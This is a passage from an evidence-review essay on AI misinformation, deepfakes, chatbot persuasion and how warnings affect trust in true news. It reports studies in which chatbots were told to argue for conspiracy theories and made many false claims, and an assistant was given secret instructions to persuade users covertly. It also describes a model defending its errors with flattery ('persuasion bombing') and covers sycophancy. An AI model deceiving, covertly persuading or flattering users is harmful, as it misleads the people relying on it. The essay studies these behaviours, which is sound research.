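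Both versions assume that people choose their sources, but on social media an algorithm selects much of what they see. In PBS's *On Settle In, Hany Farid and Amna Nawaz discuss spotting manipulated images*, Farid, a digital forensics expert, says that platforms' algorithms promote falsehoods because falsehoods keep users engaged. His argument is also about demand, but the demand is for anything outrageous or surprising and extends well beyond a distrustful fringe.

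The makers of a fake can also use someone else's reputation. In October 2025, three days before Catherine Connolly won Ireland's presidential election, a deepfake video imitating a bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster, falsely reported that she had withdrawn, according to Newswav's *UK democracy under 'immense strain'*. Because its makers used RTÉ's name, they did not need to spend years building an audience and risked little damage to their own reputation.

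### Elections and breaking news

In 2024, countries with about half the world's population held national elections, and many commentators expected AI to disrupt them. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Simon and Altay reviewed the evidence and concluded that these fears were overblown. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms during major elections in 2024. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan found no intention to deceive in half the cases, and found that most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

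This is good evidence for the demand argument, though an election is a rather easy test for it. Voters hear about the candidates for months, journalists expect dirty tricks, and the victim of a fake can answer within hours. Connolly won by a wide margin despite the false report of her withdrawal. A review of this kind can rule out large numbers of effective fakes, but not a shift of half a percentage point in a close race. The technology has also changed, as tools that turn a written prompt into realistic video with matching speech became widely available only in 2025.

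The US midterms of November 2026 are too recent for a similar review. CBS News' *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn*, published days before the vote, reports warnings and is not evidence of what happened.

In the first hours after an attack, people want to know who did it, and reliable sources often can't say. After the murder of three girls in Southport, England, in July 2024, a false name for the attacker spread online and riots followed. Rayo's *False information spread following Southport stabbings made by AI for profit* describes a report which concluded that AI-generated misinformation, funded by advertising and barely supervised by humans, had played a role. The report counted 2,089 sites around the world that publish such material and look like news pages. The people who read about the attacker wanted an answer, not necessarily a conspiracy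 theory, and somebody made money by supplying a name before the police did. A human could have invented a name just as quickly, so AI probably contributed by making the sites cheap to run.

War creates the same demand for news, and fabricated footage spread during the 2026 war with Iran. Although more fakes were available than in any earlier war, people also used a still from a genuine press conference to spread the false rumour that Netanyahu had died.

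### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) fills some of the gaps in the older studies. In October 2025 a team of fact-checkers and researchers collected 3.3 million posts from six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. They searched for about 100 keywords in each language, on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. They drew 500 posts at random from each platform in each country, weighted by views, so a post with a million views was 100 times as likely to be picked as one with 10,000. Professional fact-checkers judged each post, including videos and posts by individuals, instead of relying on a list of sources. They also noted which false or misleading posts contained AI-made images or video. The last column of the table is the product of the other two.

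| Platform | Posts that were misinformation | Share of that misinformation with AI images or video | AI-made misinformation as a share of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25.0% | 24% | 6.0% |
| YouTube | 12.3% | 19% | 2.3% |
| Facebook | 14.9% | 7% | 1.0% |
| X | 10.6% | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| Instagram | 7.7% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| LinkedIn | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |

The figures of a quarter of posts on TikTok and 0.15% of a media diet are compatible, because the TikTok researchers chose topics that attract misinformation, used keywords half of which were ambiguous or typical of misleading posts, and set aside entertainment and sport. If posts of this kind take up 4% of a person's time on TikTok, misinformation takes up 1% of their time on the app and AI-made misinformation about 0.24%. Someone who watches little except health advice would see much more. The AI figures are also probably too low, because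 the fact-checkers looked only for synthetic pictures and video, so they would have missed a real person reading out a script that a chatbot wrote.

If demand limits how much misinformation circulates, AI-made falsehoods should mostly replace other falsehoods and leave the total unchanged. The data are only a weak test of this. Between spring and October 2025, misinformation rose from about 20% to 25% of the sampled posts on TikTok and from 8.5% to 12% on YouTube, while staying roughly level on Facebook, X and Instagram. TikTok and YouTube also had the most AI-made misinformation, as expected if AI were adding to the total. But the researchers did not measure AI's share in the spring. Even if YouTube had no AI-made misinformation then, the 2.3% it had in October would explain only part of the 3.5-point rise.

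The study also bears on Williams's point about reputation. On X, credible accounts had an average of 1.03 million followers, against 115,000 for accounts that repeatedly shared misinformation. But the unreliable accounts received almost ten times as many likes, comments and shares per post for each follower. Credible sources therefore had larger audiences, as Williams expected, but multiplying these averages gives roughly 1,300 interactions for a typical post from either kind of account. Some of these interactions might be angry corrections.

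Much of the AI-made material has little to do with elections. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* found that health accounted for 57% of it on TikTok and 61% on YouTube, and that fake doctors were becoming more common. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2025) analysed 91,452 misleading posts that X users had flagged through Community Notes, and found that the AI-made posts were more often about entertaining subjects than the rest. The quiet elections of 2024 are therefore limited evidence about AI misinformation as a whole. People who are neither partisan nor distrustful of institutions may still take cancer advice from a fake doctor.

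A more recent study, *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), looked for deepfakes whether or not they made a false claim. In late August 2026, the researchers used new accounts to search Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump". Of the 400 posts they examined closely, 43 (11%) were deepfakes. In the full sample, which also included posts found by searching for AI terms, deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views but an average of 8 million, because a few had very large audiences. The sample is small and the search words were chosen for their risk, so 11% is not a rate for whole platforms. It is probably an underestimate for these searches, since the researchers counted a post only when they saw clear signs of fabrication. Five posts in which they saw no such signs carried a platform's AI label.

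Fact-checkers are also encountering more AI-generated content. Full Fact's *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025) reports suspected AI involvement in four of the charity's published checks in November 2024 and at least 27 in October 2025, though it does not present this as a rigorous count. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) says that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. In it, Joseph O'Leary describes a study of 112 AI-made or AI-altered items that people had seen tens of millions of times. Fact-checkers choose claims that are popular, harmful and possible to check, so their workload is a poor guide to what an ordinary person sees. The increase at Full Fact is more informative than the level, although it could partly reflect staff learning to look for AI.

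The supply of AI text on the web has grown enormously, but less on the most prominent sites. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran detection software on 5.1 million web pages and corrected for its errors. They estimate that AI had written or edited text on about 24% of pages by August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share was 11.6% on the few hundred sites with the strongest links from the rest of the web, and 27.5% on the least connected sites, which include small businesses and personal pages. The two least connected groups of sites produced almost four fifths of the growth. This fits the demand argument, though links are only a rough guide to readership. The study also did not measure whether the text was true, and a page that AI wrote or edited can be accurate.

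### Is half of it fake?

In October 2026 Farid gave a much higher estimate, that half of widely viewed content on the internet is fake (CBS News, *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*). The estimate deserves attention because Farid has studied manipulated media for decades, but it is an expert's judgement rather than a count.

How plausible Farid's estimate is depends on what "fake" means. CBS News mentions the estimate alongside a question about detecting AI-generated images, which suggests that "fake" means synthetic or manipulated content rather than false claims. By that definition, an AI video of a cat playing the piano is fake even if every viewer knows it, while genuine footage of an old war with a new caption is not. Farid's figure is then high but not absurd. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a June 2025 audit by the research group AI Forensics, which found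 AI-made content in about a quarter of the top results for common hashtags on Instagram and TikTok, and such content has become much easier to make since then. If "fake" means false or misleading, half is far higher than any rate in these studies, including the 25% found on TikTok for topics chosen for their risk.

No one can check the figure by eye. Farid no longer trusts his own eyes to verify images or video, according to WBUR's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026). Human coders will also miss the best fakes, so the lower counts should be treated with care too.

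Even if Farid is right, much of the synthetic half would be jokes, advertisements and talking animals, so a viewer should not assume that a reliable broadcaster's news clip is as likely to be fake as real.

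## Can capable AI persuade people of falsehoods?

Counts of fake videos and unreliable websites leave out what chatbots tell people in conversation. Unlike a video, a chatbot can answer each objection as the user raises it. Experiments on these conversations are the strongest evidence against the thesis that distrust is the main harm.

### How far a conversation moves people

The largest set of experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), took place in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025. The researchers recruited 76,977 adults online to discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models, the systems behind chatbots. They told each model to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes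 on average. The average setup moved opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. When they contacted some participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained.

Opinions of presidential candidates moved less. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,306 Americans exchanged messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US election. A commentary on the experiment, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), puts the effect at 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, with about a third of it left after a month. The initial effect is still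 larger than that of the average political advertisement. A similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs produced shifts of 10 points or more, presumably because voters had firmer views of Trump than of psychedelics. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Nobody told participants whether they were writing to a human or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Forty-three of the debaters came back for about eight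 hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved to 9.7 points but were still less persuasive than the AI. They matched it only when the researchers made it write messages of about 50 words and wait a minute and a half before sending each one.

The same team tested whether AI could also persuade people to donate money. They hired 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years, and gave each participant a £1 bonus to keep or donate to the charity. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p, compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject.

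Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. When the researchers offered a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, they found no remaining effect on donations. So a single conversation can influence a decision somebody makes that week, but it rarely changes their opinion for good. Nobody has tested whether regular conversations would sustain the effect.

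### More claims, and fewer true ones

The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from how much information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Across both humans and AI, the number of claims predicted very well how far opinion moved.

In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, telling a model to provide facts and evidence raised its persuasive effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, a bigger gain than from any other strategy they tried, such as storytelling. Giving the model personal details about the participant added less than half a point, which is reassuring about the common fear that AI will find each person's psychological weak spot.

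The accuracy results are less reassuring. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. In an average conversation, a model made 5.6 claims, of which 16%, or roughly one, were inaccurate. In the most persuasive setups it made 22.1, of which 29.7%, or between six and seven, were inaccurate.

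The inaccurate claims probably weren't what changed people's minds. When the team told one model to make things up, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," the computational social scientist David Rand, who worked on both 2025 papers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. More likely, a model pushed to produce more facts runs out of good ones. If so, a campaign could use a chatbot to spread a lot of false information without intending to lie. Telling a chatbot to be factual doesn't fully prevent this. Lin and colleagues did so, and their chatbots supporting right-wing candidates still made more inaccurate claims than the others in the United States, Canada and Poland.

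These experiments are only indirect evidence about false belief, because most of them measured opinions. A person who comes to support a tax after talking to a chatbot may have changed their mind for good reasons. Any false beliefs are more likely to be among the claims they picked up during the conversation, and participants were bad at spotting which claims were false, at least when the claims arrived quickly in a chat. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants also felt they had learned as much from the false claims as from the true ones.

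### Into conspiracy theories and out of them

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that the government had staged the 9/11 attacks. A fact-checking model rated about nine in ten of the theories false. Each participant then discussed their theory with a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for or against it. The researchers allowed the chatbots to lie, except in the "truthful" condition. The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale for all the models except GPT-5.2, which behaved differently.

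| Model | Change after arguing for the theory | Change after arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

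On average, the models could talk people into a theory about as well as they could talk them out of it. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards on GPT-4o made almost no difference. A simple instruction to use only accurate arguments helped much more, partly because the model sometimes began listing facts and ended up arguing against the theory, but belief still rose by 4.6 points in that condition. A model can mislead with true statements by selecting the suspicious-looking ones and leaving out the context, which is also how the Chicago Tribune's accurate story about a doctor's death misled readers.

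GPT-5.2 was told to promote the theory but mostly argued against it, so belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a model that resists this kind of misuse, but someone who wants to mislead people can choose a different model.

True beliefs did have some advantages. With the first GPT-4o model, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. After the researchers told people that the AI had misled them and had a chatbot correct its claims, belief fell to about 6 points below its starting level. People also seem to be more careful about repeating claims than about believing them. When participants wrote a mock social media post, conversations against the theory cut the share who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points, while conversations promoting it raised that share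 by less than 9 points with every model.

The corrections are limited evidence about ordinary life, where nobody contacts a misled user minutes later with a list of the chatbot's falsehoods. Because of them, the experiment also can't show how long the new beliefs would have lasted. The participants were undecided at the start, which probably made them easier to persuade than firm sceptics.

Chatbots can also persuade people who already hold strong beliefs. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied 2,193 Americans who rated their confidence in a conspiracy theory at about 81 out of 100. A chatbot that argued against the theory lowered this rating by 10.9 points in one experiment and 14.6 in another, while conversations about unrelated subjects lowered it by 1.4. In the second experiment, 23% of those who had thought their theory was probably true ended up thinking it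 was probably false.

The team then changed one feature of the conversation at a time. Halving the length of the replies, presenting the exchange as a debate and warning people that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, though the experiment could have missed fairly large effects. But when the AI had to argue without facts or reasoning, the reduction shrank to 3.8 points. The experiment counts against the view that people who believe conspiracy theories are immune to evidence. Defenders of the thesis can also use it to answer the persuasion experiments. If most assistants usually tell people who ask that the moon landing happened, AI may remove more false beliefs than it creates. That depends on who writes the instructions, because the same technique can create false beliefs as well as remove them.

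### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In all these experiments, the researchers paid people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026). They built an assistant with the usual features, such as web search and voice input, and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants first used it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group had a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants had an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

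The researchers asked about a payment of $1,500 a month and counted support as a vote in favour. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation shifted it by 21. The 1-point estimate is compatible with no effect, since its margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7. A more sensitive three-question scale detected a small shift of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

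The gap is partly because basic income seldom came up. The assistant mentioned it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never saw it mentioned. Exposure would have been lower if the researchers hadn't added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics partway through.

But rarity explains only part of the gap. The secret instructions raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If hearing it had moved those people as much as the open conversation did (0.36 standard deviations), the overall effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 standard deviations. The actual effect was 0.034. Low exposure therefore roughly halved the effect, and the weakness of the message reduced what remained by a factor of about five.

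The message was weak mainly because it was brief and unrelated to what users had come to talk about. The sentences that mentioned basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The effect also appears to have worn off quickly, since it was larger among people who had an opening for the subject in the day before the final survey. That comparison wasn't randomized, so it's only suggestive.

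Secrecy doesn't seem to have been the problem. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid the same participants to discuss social media with the assistant, and instructed it to present social media favourably to some of them. The shift in opinion was 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 when the researchers asked again three weeks later. Persuasion also wasn't much weaker when people knew what the AI was trying to do, as Lin and colleagues' participants and some of Costello, Pennycook and Rand's did. Whether a chatbot persuades someone seems to depend largely on whether that person pays attention to a substantial argument on a subject they haven't made up their mind about.

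Paid experiments guarantee that people will discuss politics with a chatbot, but everyday life usually doesn't. During one week in September 2026, according to figures that Velez and colleagues take from Anthropic, elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude, and requests for advice on how to vote in about 0.01%. An open campaign that moved everyone it talked to by 21 points would have to talk to about one voter in 21 to match the 1-point shift from covert argument. The people most willing to spend a quarter of an hour discussing politics with a machine are also likely to have firm opinions already. Much the same limit kept down exposure to unreliable websites.

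The limit is weaker if persuasion doesn't require a long conversation, and researchers disagree about whether it does. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. But in *Just the Facts*, a single message that addressed the person's own reasons kept about 79% of the debunking effect, and *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailoring nor interaction clearly improved on a generic message. If a few good paragraphs can achieve most of the effect, AI could persuade people through ordinary posts and emails, which reach them far more easily than a nine-minute debate.

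The eight-week trial also covers only one kind of persuader, a company that slips a political message into a general assistant by changing its instructions. Such a company might persuade more effectively by retraining the model. Velez and colleagues think the risk of losing customers would deter companies from covert persuasion, because the covert group found the assistant more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But these differences were small (about 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations), and the group trusted the assistant as much as other participants did and sent it about as many messages. The risk would therefore be a weak deterrent for a determined company. A persuader who needs to convince only one victim or one official doesn't face the problem of scale.

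### Wrong answers that nobody intended

People rarely ask a chatbot to argue with them about basic income, but they do ask it whether a story is true. They choose to have these conversations and pay attention to the answers, so the main limits on covert persuasion don't apply. Users can end up with a false belief even if no one intends to deceive them.

In February 2026 Full Fact began asking ChatGPT, Grok and several versions of Google's Gemini about the claims it was investigating, just before it published its own findings. Reporters worded each question neutrally, as an ordinary reader might. Some models misidentified pictures and footage from elsewhere as coming from Iran or Israel. Others described AI-generated political banners as real, or a fake council poster as official. Full Fact had chosen difficult claims and asked about them when few corrections were online, so its results are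 a poor guide to how often assistants get ordinary questions wrong, but a better one to how they handle breaking news, when people most want a quick answer.

Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes a December 2025 conference paper that studied both AI errors and their influence. People were more willing to buy a product after reading an AI summary, although the researchers found a hallucination rate of 60%. (A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.) The researchers also had AI fact-check real and falsified descriptions of news stories, and its accuracy was consistently low by a strict measure. Buying a product because of a summary is different from believing a false news report, but in both cases the user relies on a text without checking what it is based on.

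The harm from such errors depends on whether users check for them. Li and Aral (2025) found that people who trusted AI search more spent less time evaluating its results. Trust may also grow with use. In the eight-week trial, participants' average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the four weeks before any covert persuasion began. The increase is small, and some of it was justified if the assistant was helping them.

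Challenging an assistant doesn't always help. *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (Axios, 2026) describes a Harvard study in which professionals at Boston Consulting Group tried to expose a model's mistakes. The model often defended its output with what the researchers called "persuasion bombing", and the harder the professionals pushed, the more it used tactics such as flattery. The article also mentions the opposite reaction, familiar to many users, in which a chatbot instantly agrees it was wrong and then makes another mistake. In both cases the user learns little about which answer is correct.

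Flattery and easy agreement are forms of sycophancy, a model's tendency to please its users even when that makes it less accurate. The conspiracy experiments suggest why it persists. In the first, Costello and colleagues found that people rated a chatbot that supported their theory as more collaborative than one that opposed it, and thought its arguments were stronger. Trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people whose chatbot supported the theory, and by 0.37 among those whose chatbot opposed it. Participants had picked theories they half believed, so the chatbot that misled them was also agreeing with them. A company that trained its assistant only on user ratings could therefore make it less truthful without noticing.

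*New sources of inaccuracy*, an article on AI hallucinations, argues that remedies such as fact-checking often assume a communicator with intentions, so they are poorly suited to these errors. There may be no lie to expose and no single false story to refute, since two users who privately ask the same question can get different wrong answers. Studies that count misinformation in public posts also miss these private answers.

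A defender of the thesis can accept all this and still doubt that assistants have increased false belief overall. Suppose that, of 100 questions, a person without an assistant would get 70 right and 10 wrong and have no idea about the other 20. If they believed everything an assistant told them, and it was right 90% of the time, they would get 90 right and still only 10 wrong. If it was right only 75% of the time, they would get 25 wrong and would no longer know which questions they couldn't answer. The experiments and audits so far don't establish which case is closer to ordinary use, though the first seems more plausible for settled facts and the second for breaking news.

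General distrust of AI would be a crude protection against these errors. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI less were less swayed by both its falsehoods and its corrections, though low trust didn't fully protect against either. In *Just the Facts* and the earlier experiments in its analysis, believers with fairly low trust in AI still lowered their confidence in their theory by nearly 11 points.

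Trusting an assistant too much can also make people doubt real evidence. When Grok told users that a genuine video of Netanyahu in a café was a deepfake, those who believed it rejected evidence that he was alive. This looks like the harm the thesis describes, but it came from too much trust in a chatbot, and more suspicion of Grok would have left them better informed.

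## Do AI fakes and warnings about them make people doubt true information?

People who judge news in experiments are slightly better at rejecting false stories than at accepting true ones. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 303 results from 67 articles, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants told true news from false fairly well, rating true stories an average of 1.12 standard deviations higher. They also leaned towards disbelief, but by a much smaller 0.32 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), true stories received an average rating of 0.60, which is 0.40 too low, and false stories received 0.36, which is 0.36 too high.

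Most of the false stories came from fact-checking websites, not from AI systems, so these figures describe how people judge news in general. The lean towards disbelief also varied with study design. It was 0.51 standard deviations in studies with four-point answer scales but close to zero in those with seven-point scales. Three of the papers collected headlines automatically as news outlets published them, instead of using falsehoods that fact-checkers had picked out. In those studies, people leaned towards *belief* and were worse at telling true from false.

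People leaned towards disbelieving political news that favoured their opponents (by 0.58 standard deviations) but showed no clear lean on news that favoured their own side. They told true stories from false ones about equally well in both cases. Much of the disbelief in political news is therefore partisan. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) gives a similar explanation for why people in Sudan rejected genuine material as AI-made. It attributes their reaction mainly to motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome, and less to a general indifference to truth.

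A baseline like this includes doubt from many sources. To find out how much of it AI adds, researchers have to show fakes or warnings to some people and not to others.

### Doubt after seeing fakes

In 2018 the news site BuzzFeed published a deepfake in which Barack Obama seems to call Donald Trump an insulting name. Halfway through, the comedian Jordan Peele appears beside him and reveals that he is supplying the voice. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed 2,005 people in Britain either the full video or one of two short versions without the reveal, then asked whether Obama had ever called Trump that name. About 15% and 16% of those who saw the short versions said yes, compared with 17% of those who saw the full one. But 35% and 37% of those who saw the short versions said they didn't know, compared with 27.5% of those who saw the full one.

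Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, cite this as evidence that deepfakes increase uncertainty. It does show that, but the uncertainty was about a false claim. The share who correctly answered "no" was 50% and 47% in the two groups without the reveal and 56% in the group with it. Someone who moves from "no" to "don't know" has become less sure that a falsehood is false, which is closer to partial deception than to doubt about true information.

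The experiment is even weaker evidence of a wider loss of trust. Vaccari and Chadwick estimated that the uncertainty caused by the short versions lowered trust in news on social media by 0.015 points on a four-point scale. The videos' other effects on trust were slightly positive, so the overall difference was about a hundredth of a point. They also randomized which video people saw but not how uncertain people were, so something else may explain why uncertain people reported less trust.

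One clip may be too little exposure to have an effect. In *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust and Fuels Overconfidence* (2024), Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian showed 2,735 Americans about 18 headlines each and varied the share of false ones from 17% to 83%. People who saw more false headlines said they trusted the news less, but they rated the headlines as no less accurate than other participants did. They were also no better or worse at telling true headlines from false ones, though they became more overconfident in their ability to do so. The title of the 2023 draft ended with the claim that such exposure "fuels skepticism in news judgment", but the final version no longer makes that claim.

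This null result deserves weight because few people see a feed in which five out of six stories are false. A fully rational reader who noticed that most of the stories were false would have become more suspicious of each headline, but these participants apparently did not. The experiment also shows that people can lose trust in "the news" without believing any less of what they read, which is a reason to be cautious about surveys that measure only trust.

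Browsing data suggest a stronger link, but the direction of causation is unclear. *Misinformation in action* combined repeated surveys with records of online behaviour and found that people who saw more fake news had lower trust in mainstream media, whatever their party. Guess, Lockett and colleagues (2020) compared observational and experimental data and suggested that people may turn to dubious sites *because* they distrust the media.

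Whether people doubt a video also depends on how it looks and sounds. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which distortions and the typical flaws of deepfakes could make a video less credible. Such flaws help people reject a clumsy fake, but genuine footage from a cheap phone or a bad connection can look distorted too. The people who searched Netanyahu's café video for oddities were applying the same test to a real recording. However, the studies don't show that seeing a flawed video makes people doubt others.

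This evidence does not include an experiment in which people see convincing AI fakes over several weeks and are then tested on genuine footage. The claim that seeing fakes leads people to reject real videos is therefore plausible but mostly untested.

### Doubt after a warning

The evidence on warnings is more direct, because researchers have measured belief in true items right after showing people a warning. In 2020 Ternovski and colleagues hired an actor to play a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. They also made a deepfake of the speech and showed each of 1,396 participants either the original or the deepfake. Half of the participants saw a message above the video warning that computers could now make people appear to say things they had never said.

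Everyone then rated, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they agreed that the video was a deepfake. The warning raised this rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the real video. The difference between the increases may well be chance, but the warning clearly didn't help people tell the videos apart and only made them more inclined to call a video fake, whether or not it was.

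In the second experiment, 1,925 people who knew that Mitt Romney was a Republican watched genuine footage from 2002 in which he promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The warning raised the share who thought the video was a deepfake from 24% to 35%. It also reduced the share who said it was true that Romney had ever supported access to abortion, by 14 percentage points. When participants had to name three facts about Romney in their own words, the share who associated him with that position fell by only 3 points.

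These effects are probably larger than those of a news report about deepfakes. The warning appeared directly above the video, so participants could reasonably read it as a comment on that particular video. Ternovski and colleagues acknowledge that in ordinary life much more time may pass between seeing a warning and seeing a politician's speech, and they did not test how quickly the effect fades.

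In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) tested a warning about AI fakes that was separate from the news items people judged. In November 2023 they divided 897 Canadian adults into three groups. One group watched a two-minute video on how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney could produce a fake article and picture of Vladimir Putin's conviction for war crimes. Another saw the same tools produce a poem and a picture of a car made of potatoes, and the third saw no video. Everyone then judged whether the events in eight news items had really happened. Four items were genuine, and four were false and made with AI.

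The video about disinformation raised the odds that a participant would call an item fake by 16%. Since participants called about half of the items fake, this is a rise of nearly 4 percentage points. The effect was similar for genuine and false items. Discernment was almost absent without a video ($d'$ = 0.12) and did not improve after the disinformation video ($d'$ = 0.14). The bias index moved towards "fake", from 0.07 to 0.22, but the differences between the three groups were not statistically significant, so the evidence for a shift in bias depends on which test is used.

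The effect of the art video fell between those of the other two conditions and was not clearly different from either. Participants' comments were more dramatic than their judgements, with most of those who saw the disinformation video saying they felt scared and didn't know "what to believe anymore". People who were already familiar with generative AI were less likely to call news fake, and this gap was larger than the effect of the video. The study did not assign familiarity at random, so it may reflect age or education, but the result does not fit well with the idea that people doubt more as they learn more about AI.

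Neither team contacted participants again, but Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) did so in the United States for *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*. In 2022 they showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong mock Facebook posts about misinformation in general. The posts were fact-checks, tips for judging news, or news reports about the problem. Participants then rated the accuracy of several true and false claims. The table shows how their ratings differed from those of people who saw no such posts.

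| Type of post | US: belief in false claims | US: doubt about true claims | Poland: belief in false claims | Poland: doubt about true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check focused on who made the claim | −0.35 | +0.11 | −0.21 | no clear change |
| Fact-check focused on the claim | −0.37 | no clear change | −0.29 | +0.16 |
| Tips for spotting fake news | −0.14 | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |
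| Tips for spotting bias | no clear change | +0.10 | no clear change | +0.16 |
| News report on misinformation | −0.14 | +0.13 | no clear change | +0.13 |
| News report that put the problem in context | −0.27 | +0.13 | no clear change | +0.14 |

None of the posts had a clear effect in Hong Kong, where the sample was younger. In the United States, both kinds of fact-check improved discernment because they reduced belief in false claims much more than belief in true ones. The ordinary news report, which most closely matches media warnings about AI, did worst. It reduced belief in true claims almost as much as belief in false ones in the United States, and it made discernment worse in Poland. The report with context told readers that misinformation is not widespread, but this did not prevent the extra doubt.

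Most posts had no effect on trust in journalists, scientists or other institutions. When the researchers surveyed the Americans again a week later, every effect had disappeared, including the reduced belief in false claims. This counts against the idea that one warning turns people into cynics. The experiments didn't test whether people who hear a warning every few days remain mildly suspicious. They also measured only survey answers, so they don't show whether anybody shared fewer true stories or voted differently.

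Other studies found no general increase in doubt. *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust* reports two experiments in which such coverage made people trust news on social media less but print news more. In most of this coverage, journalists blame social media for misinformation, so readers may be doubting only the source they see blamed.

Warnings can also teach people how to recognize fakes. Ternovski's and Tulin's teams told participants only that convincing fakes exist, so it isn't surprising that discernment stayed flat. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) reports that well-designed lessons helped people spot AI-made images without making them doubt real ones. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed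 33 experiments, with 37,025 participants, on games and videos that teach people to recognize manipulative techniques. It found that the games and videos improved discernment without increasing response bias.

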